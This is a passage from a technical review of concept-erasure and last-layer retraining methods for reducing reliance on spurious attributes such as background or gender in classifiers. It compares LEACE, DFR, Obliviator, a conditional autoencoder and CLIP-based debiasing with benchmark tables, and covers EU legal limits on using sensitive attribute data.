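For a two-valued attribute, the theorem covers mean projection, SAL, LEACE and SPLICE, which all remove the single direction g. The choice among these formulas doesn't matter after an unregularised refit, so the fact that LEACE changes the features as little as possible has no effect on the refitted classifier. The theorem doesn't cover comparisons with INLP, JSE or label-conditional erasure, which remove other directions, and the choice of what to erase still matters after the refit.

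Regularisation breaks the equivalence because the penalty depends on the weights, and different weights can produce the same scores. Suppose u has variance 1 and the refit minimises mean squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. On (u, 0), the prediction shrinks from βu to βu/(1 + λ). On (u, u), two weights of half the size give the same score with half the penalty, so the prediction shrinks only to βu/(1 + λ/2). With λ = 1, the coefficient on u falls to β/2 with the first eraser and 2β/3 with the second. When there are many features, uneven shrinkage changes their relative importance and therefore the classifier's answers.

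The size of this effect depends on how much each eraser shrinks the label's signal, because the final layer needs large weights to use a weak signal and the penalty discourages large weights. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters made a version of the biographies in which being a professor and being male matched 90% of the time. The squared length of the features' covariance with the label fell to 7% of its original value after LEACE and to 0.1% after SAL, while SPLICE preserves it by construction. As they reduced the penalty, the differences in accuracy between the erasers became indistinguishable from zero.

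Most refits on small samples need a penalty. A balanced sample from Waterbirds has about 500 images, and a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. With more features than images, a linear rule can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, and logistic regression can then keep lowering its loss by scaling up the weights. The loss therefore has no minimum, and the theorem's condition fails. The equivalence applies better to the biographies, where examples far outnumber features.

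### Refitting on balanced data without an eraser

Kirichenko and colleagues introduced deep feature reweighting (DFR), a method that uses no eraser, in 2022. It relies on their finding, from the test with grey backgrounds, that biased networks still learn the useful features.

They also reversed the task, training a network to recognise the background with bird type as the spurious attribute. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary images and 93.1% after they removed the birds. Networks will therefore use either cue to predict the other, with no special preference for backgrounds.

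The class score for a whole image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, which suggests why a linear repair can work. If the two contributions add up in the final layer, new weights can reduce the background's contribution while keeping the bird's.

DFR has five steps.

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on all the training data, without attribute labels.
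2. Take held-out examples with known label and attribute. Keep every example from the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each of the others.
3. Run the frozen network on these examples and scale each feature to mean 0 and variance 1.
4. Discard the old final layer and fit a logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and sets many of them to exactly zero.
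5. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced samples and average the weights.

The strength of the penalty is the only setting to tune. Kirichenko and colleagues chose it on the split validation set, then refit on the whole set. They tested DFR on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text data sets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. The task in MultiNLI is to classify whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and the spurious attribute is the presence of negation words. The task in CivilComments is to classify whether an online comment is toxic, and the spurious attribute is the mention of groups such as Muslims or women. The averages below weight each group by its share of the training data.

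| | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

On both image data sets, DFR's worst-group accuracy is close to or higher than Group DRO's, although DFR needs group labels only for the validation set. Average accuracy falls by about four points. The exact drop on CelebA is uncertain because another table in the same paper lists average accuracy after DFR as 89.6% instead of 91.3%.

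Part of the gain on CelebA doesn't require refitting. Seo and Han's rescaled network reached 82.1% accuracy in the worst group and 92.2% on average. Refitting seems to add about six points beyond what a new threshold achieves, though the comparison is rough because the networks differ.

Later results are more mixed. Deng and colleagues obtained a worst-group accuracy of 91.3% on Waterbirds but only 81.3% on CelebA with the same type of network. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy rose from 56.7% to 78.1%, while accuracy on data like the training set fell from 97.5% to 86.8%.

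### What the refit needs

The refit should use examples that are new to the network. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew the balanced sample from the training set, worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% when they drew it from held-out data. The network had trained on the minority images in the training set, so their features no longer resembled those of new minority images. Removing the minority groups from the network's training and using them only for the refit raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 89.0%. Someone without spare data can therefore set aside the minority images before training, although the method then no longer repairs a finished model.

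The penalty matters because the sample is small. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% on Waterbirds and 86.0% on CelebA. Averaging several fits also helps. On CelebA, a single fit gave about 85% and the average of three gave 88.6%.

The quality of a network's features limits the worst-group accuracy that DFR can reach. On Waterbirds, a network without ImageNet pretraining reached only 53.9% after DFR, because 4,795 images are too few to learn good features from scratch. On CelebA, which has far more images, skipping pretraining lowered the result only to 85.0%. The original classifier's worst-group accuracy is a poor guide to this limit. DFR raised one Waterbirds network with unusual training settings from 24.1% to 88.0%.

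Refitting more of the network doesn't help. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained different numbers of layers from scratch on the balanced validation data.

| Layers retrained | Waterbirds worst group | CelebA worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last block of layers | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| All layers | 35.6% | 77.8% |

A few hundred images are enough to fit one linear layer but not a whole network. Training all layers from ImageNet weights instead of from scratch gave 89.3% and 84.4%, still below the result of training the final layer alone.

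### Shortcuts that survive the refit

A high worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that the refitted layer ignores the attribute. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to the task of telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. Nearly half of the benign images show a coloured patch on the skin. None of the malignant images do, so they pasted patches onto malignant images in the validation and test sets to create the missing group.

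| | Before DFR | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Average over the test images | 90.1% | 87.4% |

Le and colleagues report that accuracy rises from 64.4% to 85.8% in the group that was worst before the correction. After the correction, the worst group is benign lesions without a patch, at 77.7%, so worst-group accuracy rises by 13 points, not 21.

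Within each diagnosis, the refitted classifier is also much more accurate when a patch is present. This may be because the pasted patches look slightly different from the real ones. If so, the classifier could use a real patch as a sign of a benign lesion and a pasted one as a sign of a malignant lesion. Balancing the groups removes the association between diagnosis and the presence of a patch, but not the association between diagnosis and whether the patch is real or pasted.

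The researchers then mapped the image regions that activate individual features. DFR had set 96% of the weights to zero. Some of the discarded features responded mainly to patches, and some of the retained ones responded only to the lesion. Other retained features responded to the lesion when it appeared alone, but to the patch when there was one. They conclude that DFR cannot separate cues that the network has combined in a single feature.

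This evidence is suggestive but limited. Le and colleagues caution that activation maps may be inaccurate and that their findings may not carry over to other data. A mixed feature is also not necessarily a fault, because a linear layer can use one feature to cancel another's response to the patch. The important test is whether adding a patch to an image changes the classifier's answer.

Kirichenko and colleagues ran a test of this kind with ImageNet photographs, refitting the final layer on images with random backgrounds. Changing the background left 87.5% of predictions unchanged before the refit and 92.4% afterwards, so the refit removed a good part of the dependence on backgrounds, but not all of it.

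### Features that still encode the attribute

Deng and colleagues raise a different concern, about later reuse of the frozen features. When they tested DFR on CelebA with a smaller network (ResNet-18), worst-group accuracy was 80.6%. However, a linear probe could predict gender from the features with 91.9% accuracy, and a new final layer fitted to the original skewed data reached only 42.2% accuracy in the worst group. These results resemble those for Group DRO.

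Resuming ordinary training of the whole network on the skewed data for 30 passes lowered worst-group accuracy from 80.6% to 43.7%. Group DRO fell from 86.3% to 42.6%, so the problem is not specific to refitting the final layer. Adding a penalty during the original training that pulls together the average features of men and women with the same hair colour left DFR at 63.5%, though results varied widely between runs.

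Deng and colleagues themselves give the main reply, which is that the failure of a new layer trained on skewed data doesn't show that the balanced layer is defective, just as a probe's success doesn't prove that the classifier uses gender. The concern applies to teams that retrain regularly, because refitting the layer once on balanced data doesn't fix the problem permanently.

### Refitting compared with erasing

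In the two-feature example from the discussion of label-conditional erasure, the features are x₁ = y + e₁ for the bird and x₂ = z + e₂ for the background, with independent noise. In a balanced sample, x₂ is unrelated to the label, so a final layer refitted on that sample uses only x₁. Its accuracy is 84.1% in every group, the same as with label-conditional erasure. If someone later refits the layer on the original data, worst-group accuracy returns to 57.7% without an eraser but stays at 84.1% with one, because the erased features no longer contain x₂.

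The two methods give different results when the noise in the features is correlated, as it might be if poor lighting affects both. With a correlation of 0.5, a linear regression on balanced data gives the score x₁ − 0.25x₂, because subtracting some of x₂ cancels part of the noise in x₁. Accuracy is 79.7% when bird and background match and 91.7% when they differ. The refit's mean accuracy over the four groups, 85.7%, is higher than the 84.1% from label-conditional erasure, but its worst-group accuracy is lower. A balanced refit minimises the average loss over equally weighted groups, which does not require the attribute's effect to be zero.

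Experiments that compare DFR with erasure need to give both the same number of labelled examples, or the difference in results may only reflect the value of the extra labels. *CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) includes both types of method in one table, but with unequal numbers of labels. Its own method, in which a person edits weights by hand, starts from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same vector space. The method uses CLIP to score how similar an image is to each word in a list of concepts, such as "beak" or "forest". A small network then combines these scores into a few intermediate values, using weighted sums and the minimum or maximum of pairs of scores, and turns those values into class scores.

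Because every input has a name, a person can remove a concept after training. The edit sets every first-layer weight that involves the concept, alone or in a pair, to zero and rescales the remaining weights proportionally so they again add up to one. It needs only a list of the concepts to remove, with no group labels or retraining.

| Method | Uses group labels | Waterbirds worst group | Waterbirds accuracy | CelebA worst group | CelebA accuracy |
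|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | No | 46.5% | 84.6% | 23.9% | 89.2% |
| Concept weights set to zero | No | 68.3% | 89.5% | 37.8% | 92.4% |
| Projection using text | No | 58.8% | 88.5% | 32.0% | 91.7% |
| Calibrated projection using text | No | 64.1% | 88.6% | 11.4% | 89.4% |
| DFR | Yes | 53.2% | 85.7% | 37.9% | 87.0% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 67.3% | 82.1% | 47.2% | 85.5% |

The two projections are erasers that need no labels, because they use CLIP's representation of words such as "water" to find the direction to remove. Both beat DFR on Waterbirds, but on CelebA, DFR does better than either in the worst group. The comparison is weak evidence against DFR, because DFR's 53.2% on Waterbirds is almost 40 points below what Kirichenko and colleagues obtained with a network trained on the task. Deng and colleagues tested no erasers, so their experiments don't settle how erasers compare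 with DFR either.

Setting weights to zero raised both average and worst-group accuracy on both data sets. The worst-group results are imprecise, however, with a reported uncertainty of 10 points on Waterbirds and 12 on CelebA, and 37.8% is still a poor result for blond men. CLIP's concept scores overlap, which probably limits the method. Kazmierczak and colleagues note that a cat's "tail" score rises even when the photograph shows only its face. Similarly, the score for some part of a waterbird might rise whenever there is water in the picture, and removing the concept "water" would not change that. An eraser fitted to labelled examples would remove this association from every score at once.

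### Erasing for only some predictions

These corrections apply to every input, including the many that the original classifier handles well. *Inference-Time Selective Debiasing to Enhance Fairness in Text Classification Models* (Kuzmin, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) keeps the old final layer and uses LEACE only for selected predictions. The final layer processes both the original and the erased features, which takes very little extra time, and a rule determines which prediction to use.

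One rule selects the predictions the classifier is least certain about, which are those with the lowest top probability. Kuzmin and colleagues prefer a rule that selects the predictions erasure changes most. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/p̂), where p is the original probability of each class and p̂ is its probability after erasure. The divergence is 0.23 if erasure changes the probabilities from 90/10 to 60/40, but only 0.005 if it changes them from 55/45 to 50/50. The preferred rule would therefore correct the first prediction before the second, while the uncertainty rule would do the opposite.

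Both rules were tested on two datasets. The first contains tweets labelled as happy or sad, and the attribute is whether the author writes in African American or Standard American English. The second contains biographies of people in two occupations, with gender as the attribute. Fairness in the table is higher when the classifier recognises each class at similar rates in both groups.

| Predictions that use erased features | Tweets, accuracy | Tweets, fairness | Biographies, accuracy | Biographies, fairness |
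|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 61.8% | 96.7% | 90.4% |
| All | 68.3% | 75.8% | 60.5% | 92.8% |
| The least certain | 77.6% | 68.6% | 94.6% | 93.0% |
| Those that erasure changes most | 72.7% | 75.7% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

On the tweets, correcting only uncertain predictions lowers accuracy by 1.5 points instead of 10.8, but gives only half of the improvement in fairness. Selecting by the size of the change keeps nearly all of the improvement and lowers accuracy by 6.4 points. On the biographies, erasing for every input lowers accuracy by 36 points, and either rule avoids most of that loss. The differences in fairness there are small compared with the variation between runs.

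Such a large loss suggests that global erasure was the wrong choice for these biographies, in which occupation and gender are strongly correlated. Selective use limits the damage but doesn't address its cause, which label-conditional erasure might. Kuzmin and colleagues also don't report worst-group accuracy. The uncertainty rule could do little for a group that the classifier mislabels with high confidence, such as waterbirds against an obvious forest, because it would leave those predictions unchanged.

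## Removing information that only nonlinear models can read

A linear final layer placed directly after a linear eraser gives the same average scores for every value of the attribute. If the eraser is placed earlier in the network, or if the final layer is itself a small network, nonlinear layers process the erased features and can pick up differences that remain even though the means are equal.

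### Equal means, different spreads

Suppose the two values of z are equally common and a feature x is normally distributed with mean 0 for both, but with standard deviation 1 when z = 0 and 3 when z = 1. Its covariance with z is zero, so LEACE leaves it unchanged. The next layer can compute the absolute value of x, for example by adding the positive part of x to the positive part of −x. The absolute value averages 0.80 when z = 0 and 2.39 when z = 1, so the means now differ. Guessing z = 1 whenever the absolute value exceeds 1.57 is right 74% of the time.

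Even directly before a linear final layer, equal means for z = 0 and z = 1 don't guarantee equal rates of "yes" answers. A classifier that answers "yes" when x is above 1.57 does so for 30% of the examples with z = 1 and 6% of those with z = 0. With a threshold of zero, both rates would be 50%.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) bounds how much a linear classifier's answers can reveal about an erased attribute z when the classifier has two classes. If both values of z are equally common and no linear rule predicts z with accuracy above ½ + ε, the share of "yes" answers differs between the two groups by at most 2ε. This is because the classifier is itself a linear rule, and using its answer as a guess for z is right with probability ½ plus half the difference in shares. In the example, the best linear rule predicts z with 62% accuracy, so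 ε is 0.12 and the shares differ by 0.24, the most the bound allows. LEACE's guarantee is about average loss rather than accuracy, so someone using LEACE has to measure ε separately.

With more classes, the protection can fail completely. For example, suppose four equally large clusters of examples lie at the corners of a square, with z = 1 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and z = 0 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The examples have mean (0, 0) for both values of z, and a single linear threshold predicts z with at most 75% accuracy. But a four-class classifier whose weight vectors point at the four corners assigns each cluster its own class, so the predicted class determines z. Every class score has the same mean for both values of z, but z leaks through the choice of the highest score, which is a nonlinear step.

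Ravfogel and colleagues looked for such leaks in *Bias in Bios*, after R-LACE had reduced the accuracy of linear classifiers at predicting gender to within two points of always guessing the majority. Ordinary classifiers for 15 pairs of occupations revealed little about gender. Classifiers with four to eight classes revealed it almost perfectly, but the researchers had trained these to reveal gender rather than to predict occupation. The result shows that a classifier with 28 occupations could leak gender, but it doesn't show that an ordinary one does.

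### Measuring dependence of every kind

Erasure rules out all such leaks only if the erased features are statistically independent of the attribute. The outputs of any later layer, however complex, are then also independent of the attribute. The usual tool for this is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC).

HSIC sums the squared covariances between the attribute and a very large family of smooth functions of the features, whereas plain covariance uses only the features themselves. In the example with unequal spreads, one such function is exp(−x²/2), which is larger when x is closer to zero. It averages 0.71 when z = 0 and 0.32 when z = 1, so HSIC is positive although the plain covariance is zero. With a suitable family of functions, HSIC is zero only if the features and the attribute are independent.

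The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures dependence between the features and the attribute without requiring a list of functions to test. Its estimate from n examples is trace(KHLH)/n², where K and L hold the similarity of every pair of examples in their features and in the attribute, respectively, and H subtracts averages. Roughly, it measures whether examples with similar features share an attribute value more often than expected by chance. The user has to choose how close two examples must be to count as similar. A narrow setting detects finer patterns but also picks up accidental ones in the sample.

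Earlier nonlinear erasers mapped the features into a larger space of nonlinear functions and applied a linear eraser there. This prevents linear models in that space from recovering the attribute, but not nonlinear ones. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still describes the general problem as largely open. Because a nonlinear eraser may damage unrelated information, the paper uses only a projection, fitted so that the features' whole distributions match across attribute groups.

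### Obliviator

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) uses HSIC to reshape the features in many small rounds of two steps each.

1. Train a small network on the current features. Its loss rewards low HSIC between its output and the attribute, and high HSIC between its output and both the original features and those from the previous round. The supervised version also rewards high HSIC with the label.
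2. Find functions of that output that covary strongly with the information to be kept and have zero covariance with the attribute. Their values become the features for the next round. This step reduces to an eigenvalue problem, so it needs no gradient search.

Training one network in a single round did not work. The accuracy of gender prediction fell at first and then levelled off above chance, even with a deeper network.

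After every round, Akbari and colleagues trained new classifiers for the label and the attribute, which gives a curve of label accuracy against attribute recovery. They used the biographies and two tweet tasks, which were telling happy tweets from sad ones and detecting whether a tweet mentions another user. In both tweet tasks, the attribute was the author's dialect. Obliviator brought attribute recovery close to chance on all three tasks. The best earlier method left it 12 to 14 points above chance with a fine-tuned BERT and label supervision, and 8 to 12 points above chance with frozen features and no labels.

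The loss in label accuracy depends on the features and on whether the method uses labels. On the tweets, the supervised version lost very little accuracy. On the biographies with fine-tuned BERT features, occupation accuracy was still around 85% when gender recovery had dropped to about 60%. With frozen BERT features, the loss was larger, especially without labels.

Another experiment varied the correlation between sentiment and dialect. It used features from DeepMoji, a network trained to predict emojis, and the version of Obliviator without labels.

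| Tweets in which dialect matches sentiment | Sentiment accuracy before | Sentiment accuracy once dialect recovery is down to 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% |

Akbari and colleagues attribute the growing loss to skewed samples, which give a biased estimate of HSIC, but a perfect estimate would not prevent it. In the last row, 80% of the tweets in one dialect are happy and 20% in the other. A classifier that is independent of dialect must label the same share r of tweets happy in both. For r between 0.2 and 0.8, at least 0.8 − r of its answers are wrong in one dialect and r − 0.2 in the other, an average of 30%. Its accuracy on this mix of tweets therefore cannot exceed 70%, even if it can identify sentiment perfectly.

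Requiring independence from the attribute over the whole population removes too much information when the label and attribute are correlated, as LEACE does. It can also leave the attribute readable among examples with the same label. One could apply an HSIC penalty separately within each label, but Akbari and colleagues don't test this.

### The conditional autoencoder

Obliviator uses HSIC both to remove the attribute and to preserve everything else. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) argue in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that HSIC is unsuitable for preservation, because two sets of features can have the same HSIC with the original features while holding different amounts of information about them. They preserve information by reconstruction instead.

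Their method trains two small networks together. An encoder e turns the features x into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder d tries to rebuild x from the code and the true attribute z. The loss is

average of ‖x − d(e(x), z)‖² + λ·HSIC(e(x), z).

The decoder receives the attribute separately, so the code can omit it without making reconstruction harder. The weight λ sets how strongly the loss penalises any remaining dependence between the code and the attribute. After training, new inputs pass through only the encoder, which does not need their attribute. Neither training nor encoding uses the class label.

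The theorem behind the method assumes that the features x are a one-to-one function of the attribute z and some remaining content u that is independent of z. If reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of z, then the code holds all the information in u, the most that any attribute-independent code can hold. For such a code, the information it shares with x equals H(x | z) − H(x | code, z), where H measures uncertainty. Perfect reconstruction makes the second term zero, and once z is known, x and u determine each other, so the first term equals H(u). The formal version covers discrete variables and doesn't guarantee that training will achieve perfect reconstruction or independence.

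The assumption about u fails when the label is correlated with the attribute being erased. In Waterbirds, the remaining content includes the bird, which is strongly associated with the background. A code that fully described the bird would reveal a good deal about the background, so the penalty would push that information out. The encoder could reduce the penalty by recording how each image compares with others that have the same background. A typical waterbird on water and a typical landbird on land would then have similar codes. The decoder could still tell them apart because it also receives the background, but a final layer that receives only the code could not.

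Simai and colleagues tested violations of the assumption in a simulation. The content consisted of three independent numbers, and the attribute had four values that depended on the first number with a strength α between 0 and 1. At every α, a nonlinear probe recovered the attribute from the code at about the chance rate of 25%, and the two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly readable. The first number became gradually harder to read as α rose, though most of its information remained up to α = 0.5.

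Mild violations therefore do little harm, but the harm falls on exactly the content associated with the attribute, which in a debiasing task is the label. In the Waterbirds training set, the correlation between bird type and background is about 0.87, well beyond mild.

The method does well on the full set of biographies, where occupation and gender are less strongly correlated. The table compares occupation accuracy at similar levels of gender recovery, for which chance is 53.7%.

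| Source of the frozen features | Gender recovery | Occupation accuracy, autoencoder | Occupation accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56% without labels, 61% with |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Before erasure, occupation accuracy was 80.5% with BERT features and 84.8% with DeepSeek features, so the autoencoder lowers it by six to nine points. Obliviator lowers it much more, while LEACE lowers it by only about one point on BERT features after refitting. For every method, Simai and colleagues show the run with the best trade-off out of five, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

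### Does it help the worst-served group?

Neither paper reports worst-group accuracy. Both measure how well the attribute can be recovered, and both also report gaps between groups. With frozen BERT features, Obliviator narrowed the recognition gap on the biographies from 0.157 to 0.046. But overall accuracy fell much further than with the linear erasers, so the smaller gap doesn't show that the worst-served group did better.

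In an experiment closer to repairing a finished model, Simai and colleagues kept a nonlinear occupation classifier fixed and gave it features of women's biographies that the decoder had rebuilt with the attribute set to "male". With BERT features, accuracy was 78.2% and the recognition gap was 0.105. Adding the difference between the men's and women's mean features instead gave 78.2% and 0.109. The results for DeepSeek and Llama were equally close, with slightly higher accuracy for the simple shift. Removing the difference in means therefore worked almost as well as the more elaborate method, even with a nonlinear classifier. However, the simple shift requires knowing each person's gender, while the decoder could rebuild every biography with the same value.

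Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti (2024) report worst-group figures for a related method in *FairerCLIP*. They fit nonlinear maps to frozen CLIP features, rewarding dependence on the label and penalising dependence on the attribute. They used CLIP's predictions of the attribute for training and true attribute labels only for tuning.

| CLIP version and data set | Linear classifier, worst group | Linear classifier, average | FairerCLIP, worst group | FairerCLIP, average |
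|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | 65.4% | 97.7% | 86.0% | 92.2% |
| ViT-L/14, CelebA | 30.4% | 94.6% | 85.2% | 87.8% |
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 13.2% | 94.6% | 75.4% | 84.3% |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 13.1% | 94.8% | 81.5% | 85.0% |

The gains are large, but only part of them comes from the penalty. When Dehdashtian and colleagues dropped the debiasing terms on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was still 72.2%, compared with 86.7% for the full method. Much of the improvement over the linear classifier therefore came from the different fitting method. Contrastive Adapter, a rival method without such a penalty, reached 85.3% in the worst group and 94.5% on average in the first row, and beat FairerCLIP on both ResNet-50 tasks.

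FairerCLIP's penalty is also weaker than full HSIC. It sums squared covariances between the new features and functions of the attribute. Every function of a two-valued attribute is linear, so the penalty only pushes the group means of the new features together. It would not penalize the unequal spreads in the first example. These results support nonlinear maps fitted with a linear criterion, but they provide little evidence about the value of complete independence.

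Pont and Garth improved worst-group accuracy by separating attribute and task before erasure, and they report nonlinear recovery as an additional check. They describe their gains as better preservation of the task at equal linear leakage, not as complete removal of the attribute. None of these studies compares a fully nonlinear eraser with LEACE or label-conditional erasure on worst-group accuracy, so the case for using one to repair a classifier is unproven. The case is stronger for features that will be shared, because recipients can train nonlinear models to recover the attribute, as in the attacks on the chest radiographs.

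### Fitting and checking

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* estimates that fitting a linear eraser takes about nd² + d³ operations for n examples with d features. For the biographies and BERT, that is roughly 150 billion operations, which an ordinary processor can do in seconds. The fitted eraser also merges into the final layer. On one graphics card, Obliviator took 8 minutes without labels and 12 with them for frozen BERT features, and 73 to 98 minutes for fine-tuned ones. For the frozen features without labels, two thirds of the time went into lowering gender recovery from 60% to chance. The autoencoder took Simai and colleagues about 9 minutes on a faster card, and they estimate that 15 rounds of Obliviator would take 25 minutes on the same card.

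Both nonlinear methods replace the features with new ones that the old final layer can't use, so the user has to train a new final layer. With Obliviator, every new input also has to pass through the networks from all the rounds. A user who wants to keep the old final layer could use the autoencoder's decoder with the attribute fixed at one value, though this adds some reconstruction error.

To check a linear eraser on new examples, one can compare group means or fit a single linear probe. Nonlinear erasure has no equivalent single test, because a failed probe may only mean that the probe was hard to train. After one attempt at erasure, Akbari and colleagues found that their neural-network probes predicted gender no better than chance, while a support vector machine reached about 80%. Once they reduced the number of features, the neural networks did about as well as the support vector machine.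 They now report the best result from ten attackers.

Simai and colleagues also tested independence directly, by checking whether HSIC on held-out tweets was higher than it would be with the attribute labels shuffled. At the 5% level they used, about one test in 20 should reject independence by chance. On the mention-detection task, none of 20 tests rejected it with samples of 1,000 tweets, but 13 of 20 did with samples of 5,000. The erased features therefore still depended on dialect, but too weakly to detect with the smaller samples.

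## Working without attribute labels

Fitting an eraser, refitting the final layer on balanced data and measuring worst-group accuracy all require a sample of examples labelled with the attribute z, and often nobody has recorded it. Labelling takes time, and examples from the most important groups are the hardest to find. In data with the Waterbirds training mix, finding 100 waterbirds on land means checking about 2,000 waterbird images. Labelling also requires knowing which attribute is spurious, and *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth et al., 2026) points out that an organisation with a deployed model often doesn't know this.

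### Legal limits

If the attribute is personal, the law may restrict who can hold labels for it. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (Van Bekkum, 2025) describes an agency that looks for fraud in student grants using each student's age, type of education and distance from the parents' home. Any of these, alone or combined, could be a proxy for ethnicity, and the agency can find out only by comparing them with the students' actual ethnicity.

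The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in principle bans the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, disability and sexual orientation. Explicit consent is an exception, but van Bekkum notes that organisations often cannot obtain valid consent. The ban would cover the race of a tweet's author, but not gender labels for a hair-colour or occupation classifier, because gender and age are not special categories.

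*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, replaced the AI Act's exception for bias correction, Article 10(5), with a broader Article 4a. The exception covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and now also covers deployers of those systems and providers and deployers of other AI systems. They may process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. They must keep the data from other parties and delete them once they have corrected the bias.

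The European Commission had proposed the lower standard of "necessity", but Parliament and Council raised it, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the law firm Cuatrecasas. A linear eraser can still be used after the required deletion, because the fitted matrix works without the attribute. But measuring worst-group accuracy again a year later would require collecting the data again.

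### Describing the attribute in words

CLIP maps images and text into the same vector space, so phrases can replace labelled examples. Subtracting the vector for "land background" from the vector for "water background" gives a direction v, and replacing an image's feature vector x with x − (v·x / v·v)v removes its component along v. CLIP can also classify images without further training by comparing each image with a short description of each class, called a prompt, and choosing the class with the highest *cosine similarity*, the dot product of two vectors scaled to length 1.

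RoboShot, from *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (2023), prompts a language model with the task description to get harmful and helpful concepts. It then removes the harmful directions from the features and strengthens the helpful ones. The paper acknowledges that a phrase never isolates one concept, so each direction also contains some of the others. It argues that the harmful component need not be removed completely, only made too weak to determine the prediction.

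*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (Mertia, Bhutra et al., 2026) compares RoboShot with several related methods. PRISM gives a language model only the class names and prompts it to list likely spurious attributes, then to write scene descriptions in which class and attribute vary independently. It then learns a projection that makes descriptions indistinguishable if they differ only in the attribute. A simpler version, PRISM-mini, projects out the attribute directions without any learning. FairerCLIP, the nonlinear method with a linear penalty described earlier, needs a person to name the attribute.

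SEM works without a named attribute. It re-expresses CLIP's vectors as sparse combinations of many components, then measures how each component responds to ten paraphrases of every class name and to 328 neutral captions about varied scenes. SEM treats components that respond broadly, rather than specifically to the class, as probably spurious and suppresses them. It changes only the text vectors, so it affects classification by prompts but not a final layer trained on image features.

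The table gives the worst-group accuracies that Mertia and colleagues measured on two data sets, each with one shortcut. In BFFHQ, a set of face photographs, the label is age and the shortcut is a demographic attribute. The shortcut does not match the label in 0.5% of the training images.

| Method | Waterbirds, prompts | Waterbirds, trained final layer | BFFHQ, prompts | BFFHQ, trained final layer |
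|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 39.6% | 73.7% | 37.6% | 78.0% |
| RoboShot | 41.9% | 63.6% | 2.8% | 56.0% |
| PRISM-mini | 53.4% | 70.6% | 39.2% | 57.2% |
| PRISM | 67.9% | 64.8% | 87.6% | 83.2% |
| FairerCLIP | 77.4% | 60.9% | 38.0% | 42.4% |
| SEM | 52.3% | unchanged | 88.4% | unchanged |

PRISM and SEM greatly improve prompt-based classification, and on BFFHQ they do so without any labelled images. Results are much worse with a trained final layer. On Waterbirds, all four methods that alter the image features perform worse than the uncorrected classifier, even though the background is easy to name. The final layer trains on the original skewed data, so it can use any background information the text direction missed, and the projection may have removed some information about the bird.

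The results also depend on the implementation. Dehdashtian and colleagues reported 86.0% for FairerCLIP on Waterbirds with a similar version of CLIP, far above either figure here.

### Inferring groups from mistakes

A classifier's mistakes can reveal the groups without anyone labeling them, as *Just Train Twice* assumes. If a classifier used only the background, its errors on the Waterbirds training set would identify the groups perfectly. But a real network also uses the bird, so it classifies some images with unusual backgrounds correctly. Some of its errors are also on photographs that are just difficult, and after enough training it makes no errors on the training set.

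*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) deliberately trains a biased first classifier. It removes the directions that match the class names from CLIP's image features and trains the classifier to predict the label from what remains, so the classifier tends to rely on other features that correlate with the label. The method estimates groups by comparing this classifier's predictions with the true labels. It then fits weights for each estimated group, corrects for the groups' unequal sizes, and combines the weights of groups that share a label. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) searches the features of an already trained network for directions that act as shortcuts, then retrains the classifier to be insensitive to them.

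A classifier's mistakes are less useful for finding images with unusual cues when there are two shortcuts, because one shortcut can still lead to the right answer when the other is misleading. In UrbanCars, both the background and an object beside the car usually match the type of car. The ordinary network described earlier misclassified about 72% of images in which both cues were misleading, but 14% to 18% of those in which only one was. A list of its errors would therefore miss most of the images with a single unusual cue.

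### Gradient probes on a frozen model

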